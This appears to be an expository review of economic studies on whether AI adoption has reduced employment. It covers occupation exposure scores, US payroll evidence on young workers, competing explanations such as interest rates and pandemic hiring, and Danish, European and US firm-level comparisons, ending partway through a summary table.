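The best data would combine dated license and payment records from all the main vendors, a regular survey of workers to catch unpaid use, and monthly payroll records for the same firms. No single organization has all of these. Denmark comes closest because its statistics office can link surveys of firms and workers to a register of every wage payment in the country. The monthly detail is important because when Bonin and colleagues repeated their analysis with the same firms' annual accounts, the plausible range for the effect ran from about −8 to +5 percent, too wide to tell a loss from a gain.

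In the United States, the Census Bureau holds the survey answers and long-running databases of firms and their employees. Jarmin's *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics* counts these databases among the bureau's advantages compared with the late 1990s. Approved researchers can use firm-level survey records in secure federal data centers, according to *Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)* (Boettcher 2024). Vendors and payment companies hold the dates and amounts of AI purchases. Kharazian and colleagues had to pair Ramp's payments with headcounts from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. Revelio estimates them from public online profiles, which cover some occupations much better than others.

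The Bureau could collect spending data itself, but it planned to drop software details from its annual business survey, starting with the 2025 survey year. FAI's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* urged the Bureau to keep the software question and add a separate item for spending on AI.

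## Has employment fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI?

Many economists compare occupations instead of firms, checking whether employment diverged between those with high and low exposure to AI after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Across workers of all ages, the largest US payroll study shows only a small difference. From then to June 2026, employment grew by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 6 percent overall. The clear losses are among the youngest workers, and economists disagree about how much of them AI caused.

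### How to score an occupation

Most exposure scores start from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Chandar (2026), in *AI and Labor Market Trends*, explains that the scores depend on which tasks a job involves and how well AI can do them. The most widely used ratings come from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2024. People and OpenAI's GPT-4 model judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering quality. In the usual version, a task scores 1 if a chatbot alone could save that much time, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, three scoring 1 and four scoring 0.5, has an exposure score of (3 + 4 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.5. Chandar lists mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders among the most exposed.

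Other scores come from logs of actual use. Anthropic matches anonymized conversations with Claude to the O*NET tasks they most resemble, then calculates each occupation's share of that use. It also sorts conversations into automation, where the user hands over a task, and augmentation, where the user works with the model, for example to improve a draft or check an answer.

Researchers usually rank occupations by exposure score and split them into quintiles, five groups with equal numbers of occupations but often different numbers of workers. In the sample that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks, the most exposed quintile employed 38 percent of workers in November 2022, and the least exposed employed 6 percent.

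### Young workers in the payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first released in August 2025, uses records from ADP, a payroll company whose client firms employ more than 26 million US workers. The latest version follows a fixed group of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. Size is the main advantage of these data. The first version included 250,000 to 350,000 workers aged 22 to 25 each month, while the government's monthly household survey covered about 50,000 employed people of all ages.

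Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three fifths it grew by about 10 percent. If the exposed group had kept pace, it would have reached 110 percent of its starting level instead of 89 percent, so the shortfall is

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19, or 19 percent.

The same calculation gave 15 percent with data up to July 2025, so the gap has widened. There is no comparable gap among older workers. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10 percent.

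Most of the divergence came from firms hiring fewer new workers in exposed occupations, much as German factories did in regions with many robots. Separations don't explain it, because young people's departures from the most exposed jobs declined by no less than their departures from the least exposed ones. Base pay hardly diverged, although the records leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

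Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), now updated monthly, reports that since ChatGPT's release, employment of young workers has fallen 3.8 percent a year in the most exposed fifth of occupations and grown 2.0 percent a year in the least exposed fifth.

### Comparing jobs inside the same firm

The gap could arise without AI if young people in exposed occupations tend to work at firms in trouble, such as software companies that lost their investors in 2022. To remove such differences, Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave every firm its own constant in every month, called a firm-by-time effect:

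log E[y(f, q, t)] = α(f, q) + β(f, t) + γ(q, t).

Here y is the number of workers aged 22 to 25 that firm f employs in exposure group q in month t. The term α controls for the firm's usual mix of jobs, and β controls for anything that affects all of its young workers equally in a given month, such as a hiring freeze. The term γ is the change in employment in a more exposed group relative to the least exposed group in the same firms.

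Suppose a firm employs 100 young software developers and 50 young warehouse workers. If sales fall and it cuts both groups by 20 percent, γ is zero. If it instead cuts the warehouse workers to 40 and the developers to 72, developer employment is 0.72 / 0.80 = 90 percent of the level that the firm's general slump would explain, a relative decline of 10 percent.

Firm-by-time effects do not remove shocks to a single occupation. A firm that ran out of money for a software project would cut developers and keep its warehouse staff, just as it would if AI had replaced the developers. But firm-by-time effects would absorb the entire effect of AI if it led a firm to hire fewer young people in every role.

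In November 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a 16 percent relative decline in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, after controlling for firm effects. The estimate in the first version of the paper was 13 percent. Estimates for older workers were small and not statistically significant. The 16 percent figure became the headline result, but later evidence has not supported it well.

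For the August 2026 revision, the researchers improved how they match job titles to exposure scores and used workers' own histories to fill in missing occupations. Under the first version's sample rules, the estimated decline for the most exposed fifth shrank from 11.7 to 5.3 log points (roughly percent) and was no longer statistically significant, even with eleven more months of data. The estimated decline for the next most exposed fifth was 12.8 log points, close to the earlier 10.5. Under looser rules that keep more firms, the estimated declines for the two groups are 6.8 and 11.3 log points, both statistically significant.

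The current headline figure of 19 percent is the simple gap between occupations, with no adjustment for firms, so it is not an update of the 16 percent. The smaller estimates within firms suggest that a good part of that gap reflects which firms employ young people in exposed occupations, and not only the work they do.

### Handing work over or sharing it

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Claude logs to check whether the type of AI use mattered, estimating the effects of automation, augmentation and overall use together. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations with one standard deviation more automation. Neither augmentation nor overall use had a significant effect in this age group. The gap associated with automation was 3.6 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and less than one point for those over 40. For workers aged 41 to 49,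 more augmentation was associated with 2.4 points higher employment growth.

The study's best evidence that AI is involved is that young people lost ground mainly in jobs where users delegate tasks to Claude, which most rival explanations don't account for. But the work people delegate to a chatbot may be the same standardized work that firms were already moving abroad or into ordinary software. The augmentation comparison is also hard to interpret, because there is very little Claude use in the occupations with the lowest augmentation scores.

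### Two tasks in one job

Comparing the same occupation across firms can rule out shocks to the whole occupation. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) used résumés to find the employees who built AI applications at each firm between 2010 and 2023, and language models to extract what those applications did. They measured how closely each application's description matched the tasks of the firm's other occupations. If a bank built a tool to process expense claims, its accountants' filing work would be highly exposed, but their client meetings would not.

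When a firm's AI applications made a task one standard deviation more exposed, the firm's job postings asked for the related skills about 2 percent less. The researchers compared tasks within the same occupation, firm and year, after subtracting each task's average for that year across the economy, so a bad year for an occupation or a firm cannot explain the difference.

Fewer requests for a skill don't necessarily mean fewer jobs, because workers can spend the time they save on something else. To estimate the effect on jobs, Hampole and colleagues used the universities from which each firm had traditionally hired as an instrument for AI adoption. For example, if State Street recruits mainly from Boston University and BNY Mellon from Wharton, an increase in Boston University's AI graduates makes AI cheaper for State Street to adopt. The instrument would fail if those universities also changed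 in other ways that affected the firms' hiring.

An occupation whose average task exposure was one standard deviation higher lost about 14.5 percent of its share of the firm's jobs over five years. Occupations gained about 7.5 percent for each standard deviation by which their exposure was more concentrated in a few tasks, which fits the idea that workers move to their remaining tasks. Firms that adopted AI also grew faster. These effects nearly canceled out, and well-paid, exposed jobs slightly increased their share of total employment. Business, financial and engineering occupations lost nearly 2 percent of their share over five years. Food preparation workers also lost share, despite having little exposure, because their employers rarely adopted AI and grew more slowly.

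The data end in 2023, so they mostly cover earlier kinds of AI, such as prediction software. They show that AI can displace tasks without much change in total jobs, but they don't show whether this is also true of chatbots and agents.

### Interest rates and the technology slump

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that young workers' troubles started too early for AI to be the main cause. They analyzed 238 million US job postings and found that postings in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, at least six months before ChatGPT was released. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022. Industries they consider especially sensitive to borrowing costs (information, finance, and professional and technical services) employ about 38 percent of workers in the most exposed occupations, compared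 with less than 2 percent in the least exposed.

They also point out that nearly half of the decline in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI first let firms build ChatGPT's technology into their own software in March 2023, and it did not release ChatGPT Enterprise, a version with security assurances for companies, until August. It is hard to believe that firms across the country reorganized around chatbots between March and June.

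A hiring freeze can also make it look as if employers are turning away from young workers in particular. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and firms hire and dismiss nobody for a year, the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds join. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, while every older group stays the same size because younger colleagues age into it. Consistent with this explanation, postings for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

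Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), using an earlier measure of how strongly each occupation's employment responds to interest rates. The occupations most exposed to AI were, on average, less sensitive to interest rates, partly because construction is very sensitive and has little exposure to AI. In the August revision, controlling for this sensitivity reduced the gap between the most and least exposed occupations only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points.

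That offers only limited reassurance. The measure is based on interest-rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how higher rates affected software firms in 2022. It also doesn't distinguish between young and older workers. The researchers' later data are stronger evidence, because the gap continued to widen after interest rates stabilized and then fell.

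They conceded part of the timing argument, writing that losses before 2024 were probably at least partly due to other factors. After controlling for firm-by-time effects, they found that the relative decline became significant only in 2024. AI is a more plausible cause of this later decline because firms had had more time to adopt it, but charts that start in November 2022 overstate AI's role.

The technology industry alone does not explain the pattern. Excluding computer occupations left the gap at 19 points, and excluding technology firms reduced it to about 17. On the aging effect, the researchers agree that exposed jobs depend more on hiring people aged 22 or older, because more of these jobs require a degree. But they found a similar divergence in jobs that rarely require one, and among workers aged 18 to 21, though that group is small. A general hiring freeze may therefore have widened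 the gap, but it is unlikely to account for all of it.

### How long should a pandemic boom take to unwind?

Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home and restaurants closed. If firms hired too many of those workers, the later decline could be a correction.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether the decline was only a correction after a hiring boom, using firms whose records go back to 2018. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020. That gain had vanished by November 2022, and relative employment then fell to about 17 points below its pre-pandemic level. The researchers argue that a simple correction should have stopped once the earlier gain was gone.

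Their numbers can also be read less favorably. Relative employment in exposed occupations fell 13 points between mid-2020 and late 2022, a little over five points a year, and has fallen 17 points since then, a little under five a year. The relative decline did not speed up when ChatGPT appeared. If exposed occupations would have leveled off in late 2022 without AI, then AI and other new causes account for the whole 17 points. If they would have continued on the same path, AI accounts for none of it. The data can't show which counterfactual is right, and the parallel trends assumption plainly does not hold over the whole period.

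### Remote work and degrees

Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found in 2026 that remote work could explain why junior workers' share of new hires had fallen in exposed jobs. Newcomers are harder to train remotely, and the jobs people can do from home are often the ones AI can help with. When Lambert and Schindler included both remote work and AI exposure, the effect of AI exposure mostly disappeared.

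Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same analysis as Lambert and Schindler on ADP's records and got the opposite result. When they included both AI exposure and remote work, AI exposure went with a growing decline in the junior share of hires, reaching 1.5 percentage points per standard deviation of exposure in 2025, while remote work did not reduce the junior share. They also found slower growth for young people in exposed jobs that rarely allow remote work, such as bank tellers and receptionists. Besides using different data, Lambert and Schindler identified junior workers by role, while the ADP analysis used age.

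The ADP result is also open to doubt because the same analysis shows a difference of 0.6 points between 2018 and 2019, nearly as large as the one between 2022 and 2019. AI exposure was evidently associated with differences of that size even when no chatbot could have caused them.

Controlling for education weakens the ADP findings more than any other factor. When the researchers controlled for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap for young workers fell from 18 to 9 points and was only marginally significant. In the larger sample of firms that starts in 2021, it fell from 19 to 6 points and was not significant. Part of the gap may therefore exist because graduates of the pandemic years were less prepared for work, or because demand for graduates weakened for reasons other than AI. But a degree mostly certifies written knowledge, which language models reproduce best, so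 controlling for education may also remove part of AI's effect. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates, which makes the effects of education and AI exposure hard to separate. The researchers treat the estimates with and without this control as the ends of a range.

### A smaller gap in national data

ADP's clients are larger than average, and more of their staff work in exposed occupations. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 was only 2 percentage points, compared with 13 in the ADP data. The plausible range for the survey figure included zero. The two sources gave similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. The results differed most in education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs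 for young workers grew in the survey but fell slightly relative to other jobs in the ADP data. A change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may account for some of the difference.

Other national evidence is also mixed. According to Brookings, Eckhardt and Goldschlag found in the government's monthly household survey that unemployment had risen less for workers in more exposed occupations. Tucker's 2026 study of Census Bureau records found a decline in early-career hiring in exposed industries, but after adjustments, some of that decline may predate ChatGPT. The 19 percent gap is best read as a result for ADP's sample of firms, and the national figure is probably smaller.

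### Changing only the score

The answer can also depend on whose conversations go into the exposure score. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, took an existing score that combines task ratings with conversation logs and calculated it ten times, changing only the source of the logs. The logs came from Microsoft Copilot and several releases of Claude data, with personal and business use separated. They then ran the same difference-in-differences analysis with each version on 13.1 million survey records from 2015 to 2024.

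The estimated effect on employment depended on which Claude usage logs were used to measure exposure. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered employment by an estimated 0.12 percentage points with the earliest logs of personal use and 0.22 points with the latest. With business logs, the estimated effect was positive.

The reason is that the people who use a chatbot are not a cross-section of the workforce. Yin and Ogut measure the mismatch as

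ψ = an occupation's share of conversations / its share of employment.

Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32 percent of personal Claude conversations but 3.4 percent of US jobs, so ψ, the ratio of the two shares, is about 9. Food preparation accounts for 0.7 percent of conversations and 8.8 percent of jobs, so its ψ is about 0.08. An exposure score built from the logs therefore reflects both how useful AI is for a job and how many people in that job use the product. When Yin and Ogut reweighted the logs to match the workforce, the estimate based on Claude shrank by 93 percent and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate based on Copilot, whose users resemble the workforce more closely, shrank by 42 percent and remained significant.

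This criticism applies less to the main result from the ADP data, which measures exposure with task ratings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five alternative measures of exposure, and employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 10 to 13 percent with each. The criticism applies more to the automation result, which relies on data from Claude's users, although that result depends on how they use Claude within an occupation rather than on how many there are.

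Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, used AI models to rate all 19,265 O*NET task statements by whether a person produces something, such as a draft or a piece of code ("execution"), or judges whether it is right. If AI is better at producing than at judging, employment should have weakened after 2022 in occupations heavy in execution. Such white-collar occupations did grow more slowly, but this had been true in every period since 2012, with no break in the trend after 2022.

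Gan also compared the same occupation across industries that had used AI to different extents in 2017. By one measure of that use, execution-heavy occupations shrank faster from 2022 to 2025 in industries with more AI. But the estimate for 2016 to 2019 was similar in size, though not significant, and the estimate for 2019 to 2025 was zero. By a second measure, which gives more weight to larger employers, these occupations shrank no faster in industries with more AI. AI use in 2017 poorly predicts who uses chatbots now, so this is a weak test of generative AI, but it does show that a plausible score can identify occupations that were already declining.

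### From occupations to employers

Even if AI caused the entire gap, the gap would not measure how many jobs AI had eliminated. Suppose there are 100 young workers in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs. AI leads firms to hire ten fewer in exposed jobs, and all ten people find other work. The groups now have 90 and 110 workers, so the shortfall is 1 − 90 / 110, or 18 percent, yet total employment is still 200. The ADP figures are somewhat similar to this example, since total employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2 percent. But employment of every older group grew, so some young people who would otherwise have had jobs probably did not.

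A gap between occupations also cannot show why a particular firm stopped hiring. Exposure is a feature of the occupation, so a firm that used AI to do its junior developers' work and one that never used AI but lost its biggest client both add to the same decline. The firms in ADP's data are anonymous, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not check which had adopted AI. They describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of AI's effect. The pattern is consistent with AI reducing entry-level hiring, especially since 2024, but in Denmark a similar decline among young workers was unrelated to whether their employers encouraged the use of AI.

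## Do firms that adopt AI employ fewer people than firms that do not?

Most studies find no fall in total employment at firms that adopt AI, at least up to 2024. But several find fewer junior hires, and the newest Danish study finds a growing shortfall at small firms. Two teams linked surveys of AI use to the same monthly Danish register of wage payments but reached different answers.

### Workplaces that encouraged chatbots

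Humlum and Vestergaard randomly selected workplaces within each of their 11 occupations and invited all the relevant workers there to take part. The 25,000 who answered came from about 7,000 workplaces. They counted a workplace as an adopter if its workers reported that the employer encouraged chatbot use, and about 43 percent of workplaces met this definition.

They then compared workplaces that encouraged AI use with others that employed people in the same occupations, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By December 2024, total hours worked had changed by the same amount in both groups, and the estimates rule out a difference of more than 2 percent. Rates of job creation and job loss did not diverge either. Even workplaces that also provided a company chatbot and training showed no detectable change.

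The researchers also looked in Denmark for the decline in early-career jobs that appears in American payroll data. The early-career share of Danish employment, initially about 8 percent, fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. In workplaces that encouraged AI use, the share could have fallen by at most a third of a point more than in the others. These workplaces make up 43 percent of the total, so encouragement can account for at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33) of the 0.6-point decline.

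Selection into adoption seems to be a smaller problem here than it was for robots. Firm characteristics such as age and productivity explained only 1.3 percent of the differences within an occupation in whether employers encouraged chatbot use, so similar employers made different choices. Simple comparisons of pay can still mislead. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged them earned about 9 percent more than comparable workers who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to, but they had earned that much more before chatbots existed.

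A null result could also mean that the method is too weak to detect an effect. Humlum and Vestergaard's data do show chatbot users moving into new occupations more often than non-users, which suggests the method can detect some changes. Headcounts may have stayed the same because users spent the time they saved on other tasks, as 85 percent of them reported. Some had also acquired new tasks, such as checking AI output.

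The start date is a weaker part of the design. The survey does not record when an employer began to encourage chatbots, so the researchers use November 2022 for everyone. An employer that first encouraged them in the fall of 2024 counts as an adopter for about two years before it became one, which pulls the estimate toward zero.

### Small firms that started in 2023

Bonin and colleagues used the official Danish survey of firms' technology use. They followed firms that first reported using AI in 2023 and compared them with firms in the same narrowly defined industry that reported no use. Slides for an earlier version, *Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler 2026), describe a sample of about 4,000 firms with some 800,000 workers.

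Because adopters were larger and employed more people in exposed occupations, the researchers estimated each firm's employment trend in 2021 and 2022, extended it, and measured how far the firm later departed from it, rather than comparing the two groups' employment directly. Suppose a firm had been growing by 3 percent a year and had 50 employees when it adopted AI. On that trend, it would have 53 two years later. If it still has 50, it is about 6 percent below trend, although nobody has lost a job. If similar firms without AI are on trend, the estimated gap between them and the adopter is about 6 percent.

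The average gap was roughly that size two years after the start of 2023 and had reached about 11 percent by late 2025. It came entirely from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees, whose employment was by then about 15 percent below its expected path. Employment at larger adopters stayed on its expected path.

The shortfall came from reduced hiring, with separations contributing little. The number of employees with less than two years at the firm fell about a quarter below trend. Employment fell furthest below trend among young, university-educated workers. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment at adopters was about 25 percent below trend, compared with 7 percent in other occupations. Large adopters also moved jobs out of exposed occupations, but they added enough jobs in other occupations to keep their total headcount on trend. Wages did not respond to adoption.

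Among small firms, the fastest-growing adopters grew as quickly as the fastest-growing non-adopters, but the typical adopter added fewer people than the typical non-adopter. The gap also appears below the median, and a few collapsing firms do not explain the average difference.

These numbers look like displacement, but Bonin and colleagues do not claim to have found a causal effect. They think AI use and employment probably both follow from a firm's overall strategy, such as a decision to cut costs. About half of the adopters said AI had not yet been profitable, which makes it harder to believe that it had taken over a tenth of their work.

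The result also depends on monthly data, because the same firms' annual accounts give a range of −8 to +5 percent, which neither confirms nor contradicts it. In the June version, those accounts ended in 2024, so they cannot be used to check the larger gap of late 2025. The size of the estimated decline has also changed between versions, though every version shows a decline. The June slides put it at about 8 percent over two years, or about 14 percent when the researchers reweighted the non-adopters to resemble the adopters more closely.

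### Why the whole economy barely moved

Small adopters employ too few people to noticeably affect national employment. Signe Krogstrup, a governor of Denmark's central bank, took the lack of a clear national effect to mean that people who would have joined these firms had found work elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026). Myllerup (2026), in *Nationalbanken*, reported that she would not call the result a sign that AI had begun to take jobs and described it as firms adapting to AI.

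Employment fell in the Danish industries most exposed to AI, relative to other industries. Bonin and colleagues attributed only about a quarter of that decline to adoption, measured by how much adopters shrank relative to other firms in their industry. They attributed the rest to the exposed industries containing more firms that were shrinking, whether or not those firms used AI.

AI may still have contributed to those 3 points. A translation agency that doesn't use AI loses work when its clients start using ChatGPT, and a small accounting firm may lose customers to a rival that has automated its bookkeeping. Both firms would count as non-adopters, so the quarter, which comes from comparing adopters with non-adopters, does not include their losses.

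### What could reconcile the two

Both teams measured employment with the same register, so the outcome data cannot explain the disagreement. The later end date of Bonin and colleagues' study explains only some of it. By the end of 2024, when Humlum and Vestergaard's data stop, employment at Bonin and colleagues' adopters was already about 6 percent below its expected path, three times the largest effect consistent with Humlum and Vestergaard's results.

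Firm size probably matters more. Suppose adopters with fewer than 100 staff lose 15 percent of their staff and larger ones lose none. If small firms employ a fifth of the workers at all adopters, the average loss, weighted by employment, is 3 percent, and if they employ a tenth, it is 1.5 percent. A study that averages over workplaces of every size could easily miss a loss confined to small firms. However, the researchers' June slides report the same qualitative pattern when larger firms get more weight. That fits this explanation poorly, because their September paper finds no decline at large adopters.

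The two studies also define adoption differently. At workplaces that only encouraged chatbot use, 76 percent of workers had used a chatbot, against 41 percent at workplaces that did nothing. By the earlier formula for hidden users, this 35-point difference captures only about a third of the full effect, so a 2 percent limit on the comparison becomes a limit of nearly 6 percent on the full effect. This narrows the gap between the studies but doesn't close it, because Bonin and colleagues' non-adopters presumably had some hidden users too, which would make their 6 percent too low.

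#### Two ways to handle earlier growth

The choice of counterfactual path can change even the sign of the answer. Consider an adopter that grew by 10 percent a year in 2021 and 2022 and then by 5 percent a year, and a non-adopter that grew by 2 percent a year throughout. If both start 2023 with 100 employees, two years later the adopter has 110 and the non-adopter has 104. An ordinary difference-in-differences calculation credits AI with

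(110 − 100) − (104 − 100) = 6 jobs.

But the adopter would have had 121 employees if its earlier trend had continued, so it is 9 percent below trend, while the non-adopter is exactly on trend. By this method the effect is −9 percent.

The second answer is right if the adopter would have kept growing by 10 percent a year without AI. That is a strong assumption for 2021 and 2022, when economies were recovering from the pandemic and some firms grew faster than they could sustain. Comparing firms within the same industry accounts for a slowdown that affected adopters and non-adopters equally, but not for one that was steeper among adopters because they had been growing faster.

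Bonin and colleagues report that both groups followed their trends almost identically before 2023. Because the researchers fitted each firm's trend to data from 2021 and 2022, the close fit shows that the trends describe those years well, but not that they would have continued through 2025.

Humlum and Vestergaard's approach can err in the other direction. Part of their analysis gives adopters their own trend, estimated over the whole period, including the months after ChatGPT's release. If an effect builds up slowly, the trend absorbs some of it. In their results on job mobility, chatbot users were working more in their newest occupation than other workers by December 2024, and adding the trend reduces the estimated gap from about 4 percent of a full-time job to 1.3 percent.

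Even so, the two studies are hard to reconcile on young workers. Suppose a firm falls 6 percent below its path, and early-career workers account for only a quarter of the shortfall. If they started as 8 of every 100 employees, they would fall to 6.5 of 94, or 6.9 percent. That 1.1-point decline is about three times the largest one consistent with Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates for workplaces that encourage AI use. Applying each team's method to the other's sample, separately for small and large employers, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the firms and how much from the trends. This should be feasible because both studies use the same register.

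### Two wider European comparisons

Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues tried to remove selection with an instrument in *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements working paper. They matched European Union firms with comparable American ones in a sample of more than 12,000 firms outside finance, and used the American firms' adoption rate in place of each European firm's own choice. If 30 percent of the American firms most like an Italian machine maker use AI, the Italian firm gets a score of 30 percent. A rush of orders might well lead the Italian firm to buy AI, but it can't affect that score.

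One study found that AI adoption raised output per worker by 4 percent and did not reduce employment in the short run. It attributes the gain to more capital per worker rather than to job cuts, and medium and large firms benefited most. The lack of job losses among larger firms agrees with the Danish evidence. The study's instrument has a weakness similar to that of using European robots to study American towns. If a type of firm is thriving on both sides of the Atlantic for reasons unrelated to AI, it may adopt AI and keep its staff in both places, and its success would be wrongly counted as an effect of AI.

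European Central Bank economists made a simpler comparison between euro-area firms that use AI and firms that don't. After allowing for differences in size, age, investment, turnover, profitability and business outlook, they found no sign that AI was replacing jobs yet, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026). But if AI helps a firm sell more and the firm hires people to meet the demand, allowing for turnover leaves those hires out of AI's estimated effect. The result therefore reflects the displacement effect more than AI's total effect on employment.

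### American firms that spend heavily on AI

Kharazian and colleagues found the largest gains in the United States. Over the first two years after adoption, firms in the top third for AI spending per employee had 10.2 percent more staff, and 12 percent more entry-level staff, than firms that would later spend as heavily but had not yet adopted AI. The other two thirds of adopters showed no detectable change.

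Two of the three researchers work for Ramp and the third for Revelio Labs. Both companies have a commercial interest in the result, but the study's design raises more serious doubts. The gains were concentrated in the information sector, which includes software companies. Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption* also reports that a firm's source of funding predicted its AI adoption better than its sector did, and that venture-backed companies used AI more, and more intensely, than older technology companies.

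Startups often hire in bursts after they raise money. A startup that closes a funding round in March may sign up for AI tools in April and double its staff by the following spring. Kharazian and colleagues compared adopters with later adopters because firms that never adopted had been growing more slowly, but this comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of new funding if each firm adopts AI just as it begins to expand.

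The measure of heavy spending could also favor firms that were about to grow, because it divides spending after adoption by headcount before it. A firm with 10 employees that pays $50 a month for each of them scores $50. If it immediately doubles to 20 employees and pays the same rate, it scores 20 × 50 / 10, or $100, so hiring alone can push a firm toward the top third. The result shows that heavy AI spending and hiring can go together, which counts against the idea that adopters always shrink, but it is poor evidence that AI caused the hiring.

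### Fewer junior jobs, steady senior ones

Hosseini and Lichtinger found the opposite for entry-level work, also using Revelio's data. Of the roughly 281,000 firms they followed, 10,433 had advertised for a generative AI integrator by March 2025. These adopters made up 3.7 percent of the firms but had about 16 percent of the jobs. Their junior employment moved in parallel with that of other firms from 2015 to 2022, then fell about 9 percent behind within six quarters. Their senior employment had been growing faster than other firms' for years and continued to do so.

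To rule out that adopters were simply in trouble, the researchers compared junior with senior jobs within the same firm and quarter, much as the ADP study compared occupations. The decline relative to non-adopters was again roughly 9 percent. Adopters also mentioned AI-exposed tasks less often in advertisements for junior roles, which is direct evidence that the content of these jobs changed.

As in Denmark, the main cause was slower hiring. Junior workers at adopting firms became less likely to leave, but not by enough to offset the drop in hiring.

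The decline began in the first quarter of 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release and before many of these firms had advertised for an integrator, which is a problem for this account. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms held back on hiring for roles they expected to automate, though their data cannot test this. If so, part of the decline came from managers' expectations about AI, before any software had taken over the work, and that part could reverse if the expectations were too optimistic.

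A second analysis aligns firms by the date of their first integrator advertisement. Junior employment began to fall about two quarters after that date and was down 8 percent after eight quarters, with no sign of divergence in the two years before. This is better evidence that adoption mattered, since a general slump in 2023 would not line up with each firm's own date. But the analysis can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of any other changes a firm made when it decided to build AI into its work.

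### Job advertisements show almost nothing

Liu and Webber (2026), in the Federal Reserve note *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, looked for an effect on hiring plans in a much larger sample, using online job postings by 1.05 million American firms from September 2023 to November 2025. In one analysis, they compared 72 industries by the share of firms that reported using AI in the Census Bureau's survey. In the other, they measured a firm's adoption by the share of its earlier postings that asked for experience with AI or machine learning.

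Neither version showed that adoption reduced postings. At the firm level, adoption was associated with slightly more postings one to six months later and no difference after a year. On average, only 1.6 percent of postings listed AI skills, so even if the relationship were fully causal, AI would have raised postings by 0.04 to 0.13 percent in 2025. Liu and Webber treat this as zero and say the relationship is probably not causal.

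This measure would probably show a small positive association even if AI had no effect. A firm in a hiring drive posts many jobs of every kind, including some that ask for AI skills, and it will probably still be hiring the next month. The association should fade as the drive ends, as it did here within a year. The industry version avoids that problem but is less precise. Its estimate for a six-month delay is consistent with effects from a fall of about 4 percent to a rise of about 3 percent for every 10-point increase in adoption.

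The note covers total postings, not postings for particular kinds of work. If a bank replaces its ads for junior analysts with the same number for compliance officers, its total is unchanged. Liu and Webber point out that any large losses in some occupations must have been balanced by postings for other jobs.

### Freelancers, who never appear in headcount

Firms can also use AI to replace freelancers, who are not on their payrolls. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) studied Ramp customers that had hired freelancers through online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in the first half of 2022. The marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66 percent in late 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic's share rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the firms that used the marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on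 them three years later.

Stevens, who works for Ramp, ranked firms by the share of their spending that went to freelancers before ChatGPT. In the group that had relied on freelancers most, that share fell by 15 percentage points relative to the group that had relied on them least, and AI spending rose more. He estimates that the most reliant group spent 3 cents more on AI for every dollar it cut from freelance work, and that the next group spent 30 cents more.

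Calling those 3 cents the price of replacing a dollar of labor assumes that AI took over the work, but some of the work may simply have ended. A firm that devotes 75% of its spending in one quarter to freelancers is probably in the middle of a project, and its freelance spending would drop when the project finished, with or without ChatGPT. Stevens acknowledges that the heaviest users had been spending significantly more on freelancers in late 2021, so their spending may already have been falling. He makes no claim about total employment.

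Still, the study covers a form of displacement that the others leave out. If a marketing team replaces its freelance copywriters with a chatbot, the payroll register, the headcounts from online profiles and the job postings would not change, because the firm has cut no employees or vacancies.

### Which disagreements are real?

The studies differ in who counts as an adopter and which comparison stands in for the counterfactual.

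| Study | Adopters | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots | Workplaces in the same occupations that do not | No change in hours by December 2024 |
| Bonin and colleagues | Danish firms that first used AI in 2023 | Non-users in the same industry, each firm relative to its own trend | −6% after two years, −11% by late 2025 |
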